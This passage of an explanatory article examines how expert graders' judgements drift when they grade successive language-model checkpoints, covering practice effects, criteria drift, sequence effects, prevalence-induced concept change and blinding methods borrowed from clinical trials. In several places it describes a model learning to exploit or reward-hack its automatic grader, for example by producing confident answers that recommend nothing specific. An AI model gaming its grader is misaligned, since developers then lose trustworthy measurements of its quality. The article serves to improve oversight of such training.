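| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, some of which coincided with tests and coursework deadlines, so the disagreement may have come from the gaps themselves or from tiredness and distraction. Students who reach the same tweet within a minute of each other are also probably working in the same session, and perhaps in the same room, which could help them agree. When a panel of specialists works irregular hours, it helps to record when each person graded each output, because otherwise a fall in agreement caused by scattered schedules may look like an effect of the new checkpoint.

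### Grades that rise as the task gets easier

Practice can also make people more generous graders. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema (2018) argue that judging becomes easier with repetition and that judges mistake this ease for quality in what they are judging. An expert who took ten minutes to grade an output in the first round and takes four in the fifth might attribute the time saved to clearer writing by the model.

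The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes O'Connor and Cheema's analysis of 5,511 scores from the three regular judges of the television show *Dancing With the Stars*. The judges' average scores rose over 20 seasons, and neither better dancing nor the professional partners' growing experience seemed to explain this.

The researchers then looked at 991 sections of university courses taught between 2000 and 2009. Instructors gave higher grades the more often they had taught a course, and the average rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings. On the American four-point scale, that is roughly 0.4 points, or 0.02 per offering. Neither general grade inflation over those years nor improvements in teaching or student performance accounted for the rise.

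Those two studies had to use statistics to rule out real improvement, but an experiment with short stories did so by randomizing the reading order. Over two weeks, 168 students each read and rated ten stories, one a day, in random order, so the stories read on the last day were on average as good as those read on the first. Ratings still tended to rise from each story to the next. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they did not believe they had become more generous. In a further online study, a statistical analysis linked the higher ratings to this growing sense of ease.

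If the students had read an author's stories in the order they were written, the author would have seemed to be improving. Experts who grade checkpoints in training order face the same problem, because their growing leniency can look like improvement in the model. Asking them whether they have become more lenient won't settle the matter, since the students hadn't noticed it in themselves. Random ordering stops the inflation from favouring particular stories, but the Association for Psychological Science points out that it doesn't prevent the inflation itself.

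O'Connor suggests telling people about the pattern and giving them an explicit standard. Experts grading checkpoints usually have such a standard in the rubric, which may reduce the effect. But the classroom raters also had a detailed protocol, and their standards still changed.

Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) conclude in a review of research that people typically rate something higher when it is easy to process, but can also rate it higher when it is difficult, for instance because they associate difficulty with value. An expert might be impressed in round one by a research plan so dense that it takes half an hour to follow. By round five, the same style may be easy to read and seem ordinary, so the expert would grade it lower.

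### Criteria that change as experts read

Reading outputs can also change an expert's idea of a good answer, which the causes discussed so far mostly don't. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use a tool they had built to help developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were.

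When the practitioners saw a new kind of bad output, they wanted to add a criterion for it. They also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. New criteria usually lower grades, because an answer that was previously acceptable now has a fault. Reinterpretation can raise grades, for example when an expert who has read fifty answers without a list of sources stops expecting one.

In this small 2024 study, people developed checks in a short session, and it did not measure how far grades move over several weeks. Its main idea has held up well enough to shape practice. Wang and colleagues allow for new criteria in their 2026 procedure, on the assumption that nobody can write a complete rubric in advance.

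A new criterion affects some checkpoints more than others, as does a growing impatience with long answers. Suppose a panel starts in round five to deduct one point for advice that sounds confident but recommends nothing specific. If 10% of the first checkpoint's outputs and 60% of the fifth's have this fault, the new criterion lowers their average grades by 0.1 and 0.6 points respectively. Experts who regraded only first-round outputs would find a drift of 0.1 points, and a developer who relied on that estimate would undercorrect the fifth checkpoint's average by half a point.

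Many changes in criteria are too gradual for anyone to write down. The Setswana annotators kept the same five labels throughout but increasingly disagreed about where "neutral" ended and "negative" began. A developer who notices such a boundary moving can ask the experts to discuss a few borderline outputs and agree on a rule.

### The rater's state of mind

A panel may also drift because of its members' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose choices between two model responses are used to train a reward model. They propose that sustained stress or distressing material could change what these raters prefer. In particular, strained raters might favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation over ones that turn sooner to practical help.

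If a fraction *f* of judgments comes from raters in a state that raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall probability of choosing it rises by *f* × δ. With *f* at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, a comforting response that would have won 50% of its comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but does not bring it back to 50%.

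A reward model that learned this preference exactly would raise the comforting response's score relative to its rival's by about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can amplify this effect. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, this increase multiplies the odds of producing the comforting response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

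All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, and they say the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured. Most of the evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain comes from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material all day. Much less evidence exists for people who rank ordinary model outputs, and a doctor grading answers about back pain may experience no such strain.

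The statistical point also applies to milder pressures. When experts on a panel drift for separate reasons, some of the changes cancel out, but fewer do when everyone faces the same deadline or has grown sick of the same prompts. If the drifts of ten experts correlate at 0.3, their average is only about as steady as the average of 2.7 experts who drift independently.

The proposed audit would look for changes in raters' preferences over time, after controlling for prompt topic, rubric changes and model version. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. A developer who grades each checkpoint only in its own week could not run this test, because the model version and the date always change together. Testing the most direct prediction, that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, also requires records of individual raters that companies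 keep private.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

In the studies above, markers became more lenient over five checks, university graders became harsher as they worked through a pile, and students became more generous over two weeks. These results are compatible, since a lecturer's grades could fall during each evening and still rise over a career. Raters also drift toward the standard they settle into, so two panels with the same training can drift in opposite directions because they started on opposite sides of that standard.

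Drift also depends on the type of work being graded. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports mixed drift in essay scores, but over three yearly rounds mathematics scoring stayed relatively stable and the scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe. Mathematics scoring may be more stable because the rubric leaves less to interpretation. Medical answers and research plans are probably closer to the essays.

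Large scoring programmes often show no overall drift. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), 1,329 raters assigned 644,670 scores to answers that experts had already scored. Their average error, about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 2, did not change appreciably over time, but individual raters varied considerably from day to day. The same paper describes a similar result from *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011), where novices, experienced raters and team leaders were similarly accurate and changed similarly over time, but individuals' accuracy still varied.

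Steady accuracy doesn't rule out a change in severity. The 2022 study measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a rater who went from 0.2 points too lenient to 0.2 points too strict would have appeared unchanged. The testing company also required raters to pass a qualifying test, checked their scoring against pre-scored answers mixed in with the rest, and audited those who did badly. The result therefore describes how steady raters can be under close supervision.

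Averages can also hide individual drift, such as the changes Myford and Wolfe found in some raters on the literature exam. Among more than a thousand raters, changes like these largely cancel out. Suppose each rater's severity drifts independently over a campaign, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The average severity would typically move by about 0.01 points for 1,329 raters, but by 0.2 points for a panel of four specialists.

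## How outputs already seen affect the next grade

The outputs an expert has already graded in a session can affect the next grade. Psychologists call the effect assimilation when the grade moves toward the earlier ones and contrast when it moves away from them. For example, an answer that deserves a 6 but follows several that earned a 9 might get a 7 with assimilation or a 5 with contrast. A change in the mix of good and bad outputs can also shift the boundary of a category. An expert who now rarely sees dangerous advice, for instance, may start to count a vague warning as dangerous.

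### Anchoring with a rubric in hand

Assimilation resembles anchoring, a mental shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People estimating a number often start from a value at hand and adjust it, usually not far enough. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

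An expert choosing a score from 0 to 100 may likewise start from the last score they gave. A rubric provides another starting point, but only if it explains the difference between a 60 and a 70. Yes-or-no criteria have no number to adjust, so anchoring in this strict sense shouldn't affect them. In checkpoint grading, "anchoring" also covers any influence of an earlier output or grade on a later grade. Anchor items, a separate concept, are outputs that experts grade twice so that developers can measure drift.

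Graders compare answers with one another even when they have a rubric. In Davis's study, experienced teachers' scores on a speaking test correlated slightly with the score they had just given. The more accurate and consistent teachers replayed the example answers more often, perhaps because the examples gave them a steadier comparison than the previous test-taker's answer.

Anchors seem to influence people's estimates more when people see them first. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people made numerical estimates from background information and saw an anchor either before or after it. Their estimates were on average 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. Developers who show experts the automatic grader's score should therefore at least wait until the experts have read the output, and preferably until they have graded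 it.

A shared anchor can also make experts look more reliable. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), small groups rated chatbots for readability and coherence, with or without an anchor. The anchor raised agreement in three of four comparisons, in one case from 0.15 to 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But people who start from the same number tend to give similar ratings, whether or not those ratings are right. If agreement rises after a developer adds a scored example to the instructions, the grades may be no more accurate than before.

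Anchoring can happen within one output. Gardiner (2004) manipulated the errors in student essays and found that raters rarely revised the impression they had formed in the first half. Ratings were generally higher when clumsy writing came late rather than early. If training moved a model's mistakes toward the end of its answers, experts might grade it more generously even though it made as many as before.

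Automatic graders may have a similar weakness when their prompts include earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of the eight language models tested gave lower scores when shown earlier ones. Other changes to the prompt, such as presenting the text as a revision, may explain part of the drop. A developer can avoid the problem by having the grader score each output in a fresh prompt.

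### Scores that follow the previous ones

Large exams are useful for studying assimilation because examiners can distribute essays at random and record the order of marking. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. For each score, the study counted how many of the rater's previous nine scores were high (at least 16 out of 20).

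After allowing for students' other English scores, essays that followed nine high scores received 1.8 points more than essays that followed none, but runs of nine were very rare. Essays that followed four high scores received 0.6 points more than essays that followed one. That is 13% of a standard deviation, and would be 0.3 points on a 10-point scale.

The estimated effect varied greatly between raters, from almost zero to 4.5 points in the extreme comparison of nine high scores with none. Seven raters showed no clear effect. Raters who had marked more of these exams were less susceptible. Severe raters were more susceptible, as were those whose essays more often needed a third opinion because the first two scores were far apart. A developer looking for sequence effects could therefore start with the experts who disagree most with their colleagues.

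Attali also found assimilation in 2011, among professional raters on a large standardised test. According to the Chinese study, Attali attributed it to experienced raters working semi-automatically, and found that the effect was weaker when more time passed between ratings.

These correlations don't prove that one essay changes the next grade, because a rater who is generous for an hour and strict for the next would also produce runs of similar scores, and longer intervals would weaken that pattern too. Either way, the effect would be easy to miss in a measure of agreement, since the number of recent high scores accounts for roughly less than 1% of the variance in the Chinese scores. The effect could matter more in checkpoint grading, where a better model might raise the recent scores throughout a round.

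### Scores that move the other way

Earlier experiments on essay grading mostly found a contrast effect. In 1975, Hales and Tokar had college students grade the same mediocre essays after either good or poor ones, and the mediocre essays scored higher after the poor ones. Because the researchers chose the order, this is better evidence that earlier essays affect later grades than a correlation in exam records. But the raters in such experiments were usually untrained and graded only a few essays.

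Contrast also occurs in professional assessment. Ramineni found it in 2008 in ratings from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, using a method similar to the Chinese study's. Doctors grading a medical model may therefore not show the same assimilation as professional essay raters.

Data annotators sometimes notice contrast effects in their own scoring. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

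Whether an earlier item produces assimilation or contrast in the next grade seems to depend partly on how similar the items are. *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence*, by the psychologist Robin Kramer (The Conversation, 2017), describes an experiment in which researchers could produce either effect by telling people that two consecutive gymnasts had the same nationality or different ones. Kramer's own study found contrast in Olympic synchronised diving. Judges in that sport look for tiny differences between two partners, and Kramer suggests that they keep looking for differences when the next pair dives.

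Assimilation is also more likely when experts are confident, or when they lack the time or energy to compare outputs carefully. Contrast may be more likely when they view outputs for longer. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) mentions the gambler's fallacy as another possible cause of contrast. After giving four high grades in a row, for example, an expert may feel that a low one is due.

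Rating an item can increase its contrast with the next one. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) builds on experiments in which people saw two items, one appealing and one unappealing. They judged the second item more extremely if they had rated the first than if they had only looked at it. The paper also reports evidence of this effect in opinion surveys of 868 people. If the effect carries over to model outputs, grading a very bad answer would raise the next answer's grade more than just reading the bad answer would.

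Experts who grade checkpoints could show assimilation at some times and contrast at others. Answers to similar prompts from one checkpoint look alike, and tired experts may grade them almost automatically, which makes assimilation more likely. Contrast is more likely when a new checkpoint has a noticeably different style, especially if the experts are fresh and looking for faults. A developer therefore can't assume that the bias always runs in one direction and subtract a fixed correction.

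### Order effects when people judge language models

Recent evidence from language-model outputs is mostly about a response's position on the screen. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four responses from different models, shown in random order. Without position bias, the response in each position would be ranked first about 25% of the time. The response in the last position was ranked first 28.6% of the time, and those in the other positions between 23% and 24%.

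Language models simulating these people had a different bias. One type of simulator ranked the first response best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. At these rates, if a developer always displayed four equally good checkpoints from oldest to newest, human judges would rank the newest best about 4 percentage points too often, and the simulator would do so about 10 points too rarely.

If experts compare outputs anyway, a developer can ask for comparisons directly and choose which outputs they compare. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators detected known differences in quality better by comparing outputs than by applying expert-written rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric. But annotators comparing outputs preferred the higher-quality one only 67% of the time.

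Comparison doesn't always help. When Davis had teachers compare pairs of recorded answers, they distinguished between speakers less well than when they scored each recording separately. This may be because they had to remember the first recording while listening to the second. Experts can look back and forth between two written answers, though this becomes harder if each is several pages long.

### Categories that widen as faults become rare

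Assimilation and contrast usually involve the items just before the current one. Grades can also shift more slowly when one kind of item becomes less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this in seven studies of Harvard students, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*.

In the first study, 21 students judged 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. For one group, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there from the 351st dot on. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw an even mix throughout did not change.

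The effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked for consistent answers, and when they offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When the share of blue dots instead rose from 6% to 50%, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

A similar change occurred when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening. In the study closest to expert grading, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For one group, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

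A later experiment also found the effect in judgements of body size, as Dolan (2022) describes in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*. But Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal or depends on context. On FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, a researcher has nominated the 2018 paper for replication with new data and is looking for collaborators.

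Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast prevalence-induced concept change with an opposite effect in visual search. When targets are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Feedback may partly explain the difference. Someone looking for a particular object can find out whether it was there, but the students judging dots could not learn from their mistakes because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue.

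Grading a medical answer can involve both judging whether advice is too vague, which is like deciding whether a dot is blue, and finding one wrong dose in a long answer, which is more like visual search. As training removes gross errors, an expert might therefore become stricter about mild faults and more likely to miss the serious errors that remain.

The first of these changes could hide much of a model's progress. Suppose 30% of the first checkpoint's outputs contain a gross error and another 30% have only a mild fault. The experts fail all the outputs with gross errors and 10% of those with mild faults, or 33% overall. By the sixth checkpoint, training has cut gross errors to 5% but left the share with only mild faults unchanged. The experts would fail 8% of these outputs under their original standard, but 23% if they now fail 60% of those with mild faults.

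The failure rate should have fallen by 25 percentage points, but the experts record a fall of only 10. A sound grader that still applied the original standard would pass 92% of outputs, while the experts would pass 77%. The developer would see a 15-point gap even though the grader had not changed.

Experts can grade from a written rubric, whereas the students had no written definition of blue or unethical. A rubric with examples of borderline faults might slow the widening, but Levari and colleagues did not test that. Reminding experts to stay consistent probably isn't enough, since instructions and incentives did little to help the students.

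### What this predicts for checkpoints in training order

None of these studies had experts grade successive checkpoints, so every prediction in the table is an inference. The predictions are for a model that improves, with one new checkpoint graded in each round. They leave out any expectations experts form from knowing which checkpoint they are grading. The last column compares the gap with what it would be if experts judged each output independently of the others.

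| Possible effect | What may happen as the model improves | Experts' grades for later checkpoints | Gap, G − E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with early outputs | Experts still compare new outputs with the weak ones from round one | Too high | Falls |
| Contrast with recent outputs | Experts get used to strong outputs and grade the same flaw more harshly | Too low | Rises |
| Assimilation to early grades | Experts start from the low grades they gave before and adjust too little | Too low | Rises |
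| Assimilation to recent grades | A run of high grades raises the next one | Too high | Falls |
| Widening categories | Experts count milder faults as errors once gross ones are rare | Too low | Rises |
| Missing rare errors | Experts overlook some of the few gross errors that remain | Too high | Falls |

Several of these effects may operate at once and partly cancel out.

Early outputs probably influence a grade less than recent ones do, because sequence effects tend to fade as the time between items grows. With several weeks between rounds, most of the outputs fresh in an expert's mind come from the checkpoint they are now grading. As a rough estimate from the Chinese figures, if training increased the number of high scores among the previous nine from one to four, assimilation could raise the experts' grades by an extra 0.3 points on a 10-point scale. This assumes that a run of high scores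 has the same effect whether it comes from a better model or from luck. If experts get used to the new level, the extra rise may disappear.

Widening categories may be a greater concern, because a successful training run resembles the experiment in that faults become rarer while the experts keep grading. Shuffling old and new outputs together would at least lead the experts to apply the same standard to both.

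The effect could also work in reverse if the model gets worse. Suppose it learns to write confident answers that recommend nothing specific, and the grader rewards them. As these answers become more common, the experts may stop counting the milder cases as faults, just as the students became less willing to call borderline dots blue when blue dots were common. The experts' grades would then be too high for the same outputs the grader overrates, so the gap would understate the grader's decay.

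## Expectations about later checkpoints, and how to blind experts to them

An expert who knows that an output comes from a late checkpoint has expectations about its quality before reading it. Developers train models to improve them, so the expert may expect a good answer and read it charitably. An expert who has heard that models learn to exploit their graders may instead expect a polished answer with little substance, and look for faults they would have missed in an early output. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* calls this the Pygmalion or Rosenthal effect, in which investigators looking for a particular response tend to see it even when it isn't there.

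Blinding prevents expectations about later checkpoints from biasing an expert's grades by hiding which checkpoint produced an output and when. Most of the evidence on whether blinding matters comes from clinical trials, where assessors may know which patients received the new treatment.

### How expectations change the gap

Suppose a late checkpoint's outputs deserve an average of 6.0 and the grader scores them correctly. Experts who expect improvement give them 6.4, so the grader looks 0.4 points too strict. Experts who suspect reward hacking give them 5.6, so the grader looks 0.4 points too generous. If the grader had in fact become 0.4 points too generous, the optimistic experts' average would match the grader's and hide the error.

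This can happen even with careful experts, because it is reasonable to rely partly on what one already knows when an answer is hard to judge. Suppose an expert expects early outputs to deserve a 5 and late ones a 7, and gives that expectation a fifth of the weight in each grade. If both checkpoints really deserve a 6, the early one gets 5.8 and the late one 6.2. If the model had improved, the expectation might make individual grades more accurate. But the developer wants to find out whether it improved, and the grades now partly reflect the expert's assumption that it did.

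Regrading old outputs may not reveal the problem. If experts know the outputs are old, they will probably grade them with the same expectation as before. The two sets of grades could then match perfectly, and the developer would conclude that the standard had stayed the same.

### Trials with two sets of assessors

In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judged the same patients, and only one set knew who had received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Each trial had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, and most outcomes required a good deal of judgement.

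The review compared odds ratios, each of which is the odds of failure in a trial's treated group divided by the odds in its control group. The odds are failures divided by successes, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%.

For example, suppose blinded assessors find that treatment failed in 50% of control patients and 40% of treated patients. The odds ratio is 0.67, and multiplying it by 0.64 gives 0.43. If the control group's failure rate stays at 50%, the treated group's rate is then 30%, and the apparent benefit doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

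Unblinded assessors were more lenient with all patients, especially treated ones. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors did for the treated groups and 18% fewer for the control groups. Equal leniency towards both groups would have biased the comparison much less.

Agreement between the two sets of assessors did little to reveal the bias. In the 12 trials with suitable data, they agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Changing the assessments of a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In a comparison of 100 early outputs with 100 late ones, 3% is six outputs. If knowing the checkpoint led experts to pass six late outputs they would otherwise have failed, the late pass rate would be six percentage points too high, even though 97% of their decisions would be unchanged.

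The bias varied widely. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials but not in the other six. Some assessors may overcorrect because they worry about favouring the new treatment. An expert who wants to seem tough on the latest checkpoint could do the same.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, applied the same method to trials that measure the time until an event. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* brings together the group's results. Hazard ratios compare how quickly events occur in two groups, and those from unblinded assessors were 0.73 times those from blinded assessors (0.57 to 0.93). On rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).

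Of these outcomes, rating scales are the most similar to an expert's grade. If grades had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a 10-point scale, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would add about a third of a point to the difference between two checkpoints.

### The study that found no average effect

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) used a different method and reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. Their MetaBLIND study covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined trials of similar treatments. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the blinded trials with the unblinded ones.

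For assessors of subjective outcomes, the analysis covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. The average odds ratio in unblinded trials was 1.01 times that in blinded trials (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), so there was no sign of exaggeration. Nor was there evidence of more bias where outcomes needed more judgement. The ratios were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10 for low, moderate and high subjectivity, all with wide intervals. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a similar null result for side effects in 858 drug trials, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07).

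The two methods are open to different errors. When both readings are of the same patients, differences between patients can't explain a difference between the readings. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which may differ in much besides blinding. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues note that trials resembling everyday practice may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. That could cancel out an exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Some blinded assessors may also have worked out who received the treatment, which would make the blinded and unblinded trials more alike.

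But trials with two sets of assessors are rare and may not be typical. Their assessors also sometimes differed in ways besides blinding. For instance, one might examine a wound while the other looked at a photograph of it.

Although the two averages differ, their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reviews both kinds of evidence and also concludes that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, with moderate certainty for comparisons within trials and low certainty for comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues, who had not expected their result, still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

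For checkpoint grading, the comparisons within trials seem more relevant. A developer wants to know how experts would have graded the same outputs without knowing where they came from, which is nearly what Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured. Even if the average bias across medicine were near zero, a developer's single panel could still be biased. If half of all panels expected improvement and half expected reward hacking, their biases might cancel across the industry but still distort every training run.

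### Smaller effects under strict criteria

Cancer trials provide a large comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors who work from written criteria. Doctors at each hospital judge from scans whether a tumour has grown, and in many trials they know which treatment the patient is receiving. Drug companies often pay for a second, central review by people who don't know.

Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)*, compared hazard ratios from central review with those from the hospitals for more than 32,000 patients. They divided the central-review ratio by the hospital ratio, so a result above 1 means the hospitals' assessments showed a larger benefit. The average was 1.044 across all trials, 1.062 in trials where doctors knew the treatment, and 1.014 in double-blind trials, where neither doctors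 nor patients knew it.

The last two figures differ in the direction that expectation would predict, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Central and local review led to the same conclusion about statistical significance in 40 of 46 comparisons. In five of the remaining six, only local review showed a significant benefit.

Larger differences were more common when doctors knew the treatment. Central review found a benefit more than 15% weaker than the doctors did in 14 of 38 such comparisons, against 3 of 17 in double-blind trials. These differences tended to occur in smaller trials. Lian and colleagues argue that companies could often do without central review, and they work for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which pay for it. But they included every eligible Roche trial from 2006 to 2020, whatever its outcome.

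A stroke trial in the Netherlands provides similar evidence. In the trial, described in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), a research nurse telephoned 500 patients and used a fixed set of questions to score their disability from 0 to 6. Nobody had told the nurse which patients had received the new treatment, but patients could accidentally reveal it. Blinded neurologists then scored written reports of the interviews.

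The nurse's score differed from the neurologists' final score for 53 patients, never by more than one point, and about as often in the treated group as in the control group. The treatment's odds ratio (higher was better in this trial) was 1.60 with the nurse's scores and 1.67 with the neurologists'. But the neurologists depended on the nurse's reports, so they could not have corrected a bias in them.

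Grades that depend more on visual judgement may be more vulnerable to expectations, though the evidence is thin. *Enhancing open clinical trials through blinded evaluations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared blinded and unblinded grades of infected feet in 11 diabetic patients. The two disagreed on 8 of 22 grades, and the unblinded grade was more favourable to the treatment in six of those eight. A six-to-two split could easily arise by chance.

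If these results carry over, yes-or-no rubric criteria should protect experts from their expectations better than a single score from 0 to 100, but the evidence is mixed. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a larger average bias for highly subjective outcomes than for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant, and MetaBLIND found no such trend. A developer shouldn't assume that a detailed rubric makes blinding unnecessary.

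### Knowing the time order

Doctors in a clinical trial don't know in advance whether the new treatment works, but someone who knows which of two X-rays came first may have more reason to expect a particular result. In rheumatoid arthritis, for example, joint damage usually builds up over the years. If a later X-ray appears to show less damage than an earlier one, the most likely explanation may be a slightly different angle or a reading error.

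Researchers who measure joint damage have long disagreed over whether readers should know the order in which a patient's X-rays were taken. Landewé and van der Heijde explain in *Radiographic progression in rheumatoid arthritis* that readers score all of a patient's X-rays together because the scores are closely correlated, often above 0.9. Readers know the order in "chronological reading" but not in "paired reading".

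Scoring the same patient's X-rays together makes change much easier to see. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a patient's two scores correlate at 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. For X-rays of two unrelated patients, it would be about 14. Both kinds of reading have this advantage, but chronological reading also lets experts use what they know about the direction in which damage normally moves.

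*Reading radiographs in chronological order, in pairs or as single films (1999)* compared scoring X-rays in known order, in hidden order and one at a time, using two groups of 10 and 12 patients. It concludes that the choice matters for how well a trial can tell treatments apart. *Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency* had two experienced readers repeatedly score X-rays taken of 62 patients over 11 years. It concludes that knowing the order makes readings more efficient and doesn't bias them.

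Comparing the two kinds of reading alone makes it hard to rule out bias, because a clearer rise in damage under known order could mean that readers see real change more accurately or that they see what they expect. An outside standard helps distinguish these explanations. Bruynesteyn, van der Heijde and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting radiological changes in rheumatoid arthritis that are considered important*, examined how knowing the order affects sensitivity (the share of important changes that readers detect) and specificity. A reader who expects damage could gain sensitivity by reporting more of it, but would lose specificity by raising more false alarms.

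A reasonable expectation that later checkpoints are better can lead experts to record improvement that didn't happen. Suppose an expert compares an early and a late answer to the same prompt, and the model hasn't improved at all. The expert's impression of the difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expert records the difference when the late answer seems better, but assumes a misreading and records no change when it seems worse. The average recorded improvement is then 0.4 points, and grading more outputs won't reduce it.

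The expectation that joints don't heal also became less safe. By around 2000, as van der Heijde and colleagues describe, treatments could stop the damage completely in many patients, and some patients' later X-rays scored lower than their earlier ones. A few reports of actual repair followed, but nobody had ruled out reader bias as the explanation. Readers who knew the order of the X-rays might have dismissed a real repair because they believed joints never heal, or imagined one because they hoped for it.

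The same problem is more serious in model training, because later checkpoints may get worse once the model begins to exploit the grader. An expert who has learned over five rounds that newer means better will be most misled if the sixth checkpoint is worse, which is when the developer most needs an independent opinion. Knowing the order may help an expert see small differences, but the developer can keep most of that benefit by showing two answers to the same prompt without saying which is newer. The benefit will be smaller than for X-rays, because two answers to the same prompt can differ far more than two X-rays of the same hand.

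### A trial that hid the order of patient videos

*Efficacy and safety of N-acetyl-l-leucine in Niemann–Pick disease type C* (Bremova-Ertl, Claassen and colleagues, 2021) reports a drug trial that shows how to hide time order. The disease is rare, inherited and fatal, and it damages the nervous system. Every patient in the trial took the drug for about six weeks and then went without it for about six more. There was no placebo, so patients and their doctors knew when treatment was under way.

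At each stage, the hospitals filmed the patient doing the same task, either walking eight metres or putting pegs into holes. They sent the videos straight to an outside laboratory, which randomly chose one of six viewing orders for each patient. The laboratory arranged each patient's videos into three pairs and replaced the patient's identity and the visit with a barcode and a reading number. Only the laboratory's trial team could see the viewing orders.

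Two neurologists then watched each pair and scored the change from the first video to the second, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They didn't know whether the first video came from before, during or after treatment. A third neurologist stepped in if their scores differed by more than a point.

The researchers subtracted the change after treatment stopped from the change during treatment, so a positive result meant that patients improved on the drug, worsened without it, or both. The average difference was 0.86 points among 32 patients (p = 0.029). Blinding the neurologists couldn't remove the effect of the patients' own expectations, because someone who believes in a drug may walk faster while taking it. A language model's saved outputs don't have this problem, since expectations can't change them.

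### A blinding procedure for checkpoints

A developer can adapt the same arrangement by giving one person, or a small team, the key that links each output to its checkpoint. The key holder should not train the model, recruit the experts or answer their questions. A company too small for a separate team can have a script assign random codes to the outputs and save the key in an encrypted file that nobody opens until the experts have submitted their final grades.

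The key holder then removes anything around an output that could reveal its checkpoint.

| Detail | What it reveals | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| File and folder names | Often contain the checkpoint number | Replace them with random codes |
| Dates and times | Show when the model wrote the output | Remove them from the page and the file's properties |
| Output numbers | Rise over time if the system assigns them in order | Use codes with no sequence |
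| Batch labels | Group outputs from one checkpoint together | Keep them only in the key |
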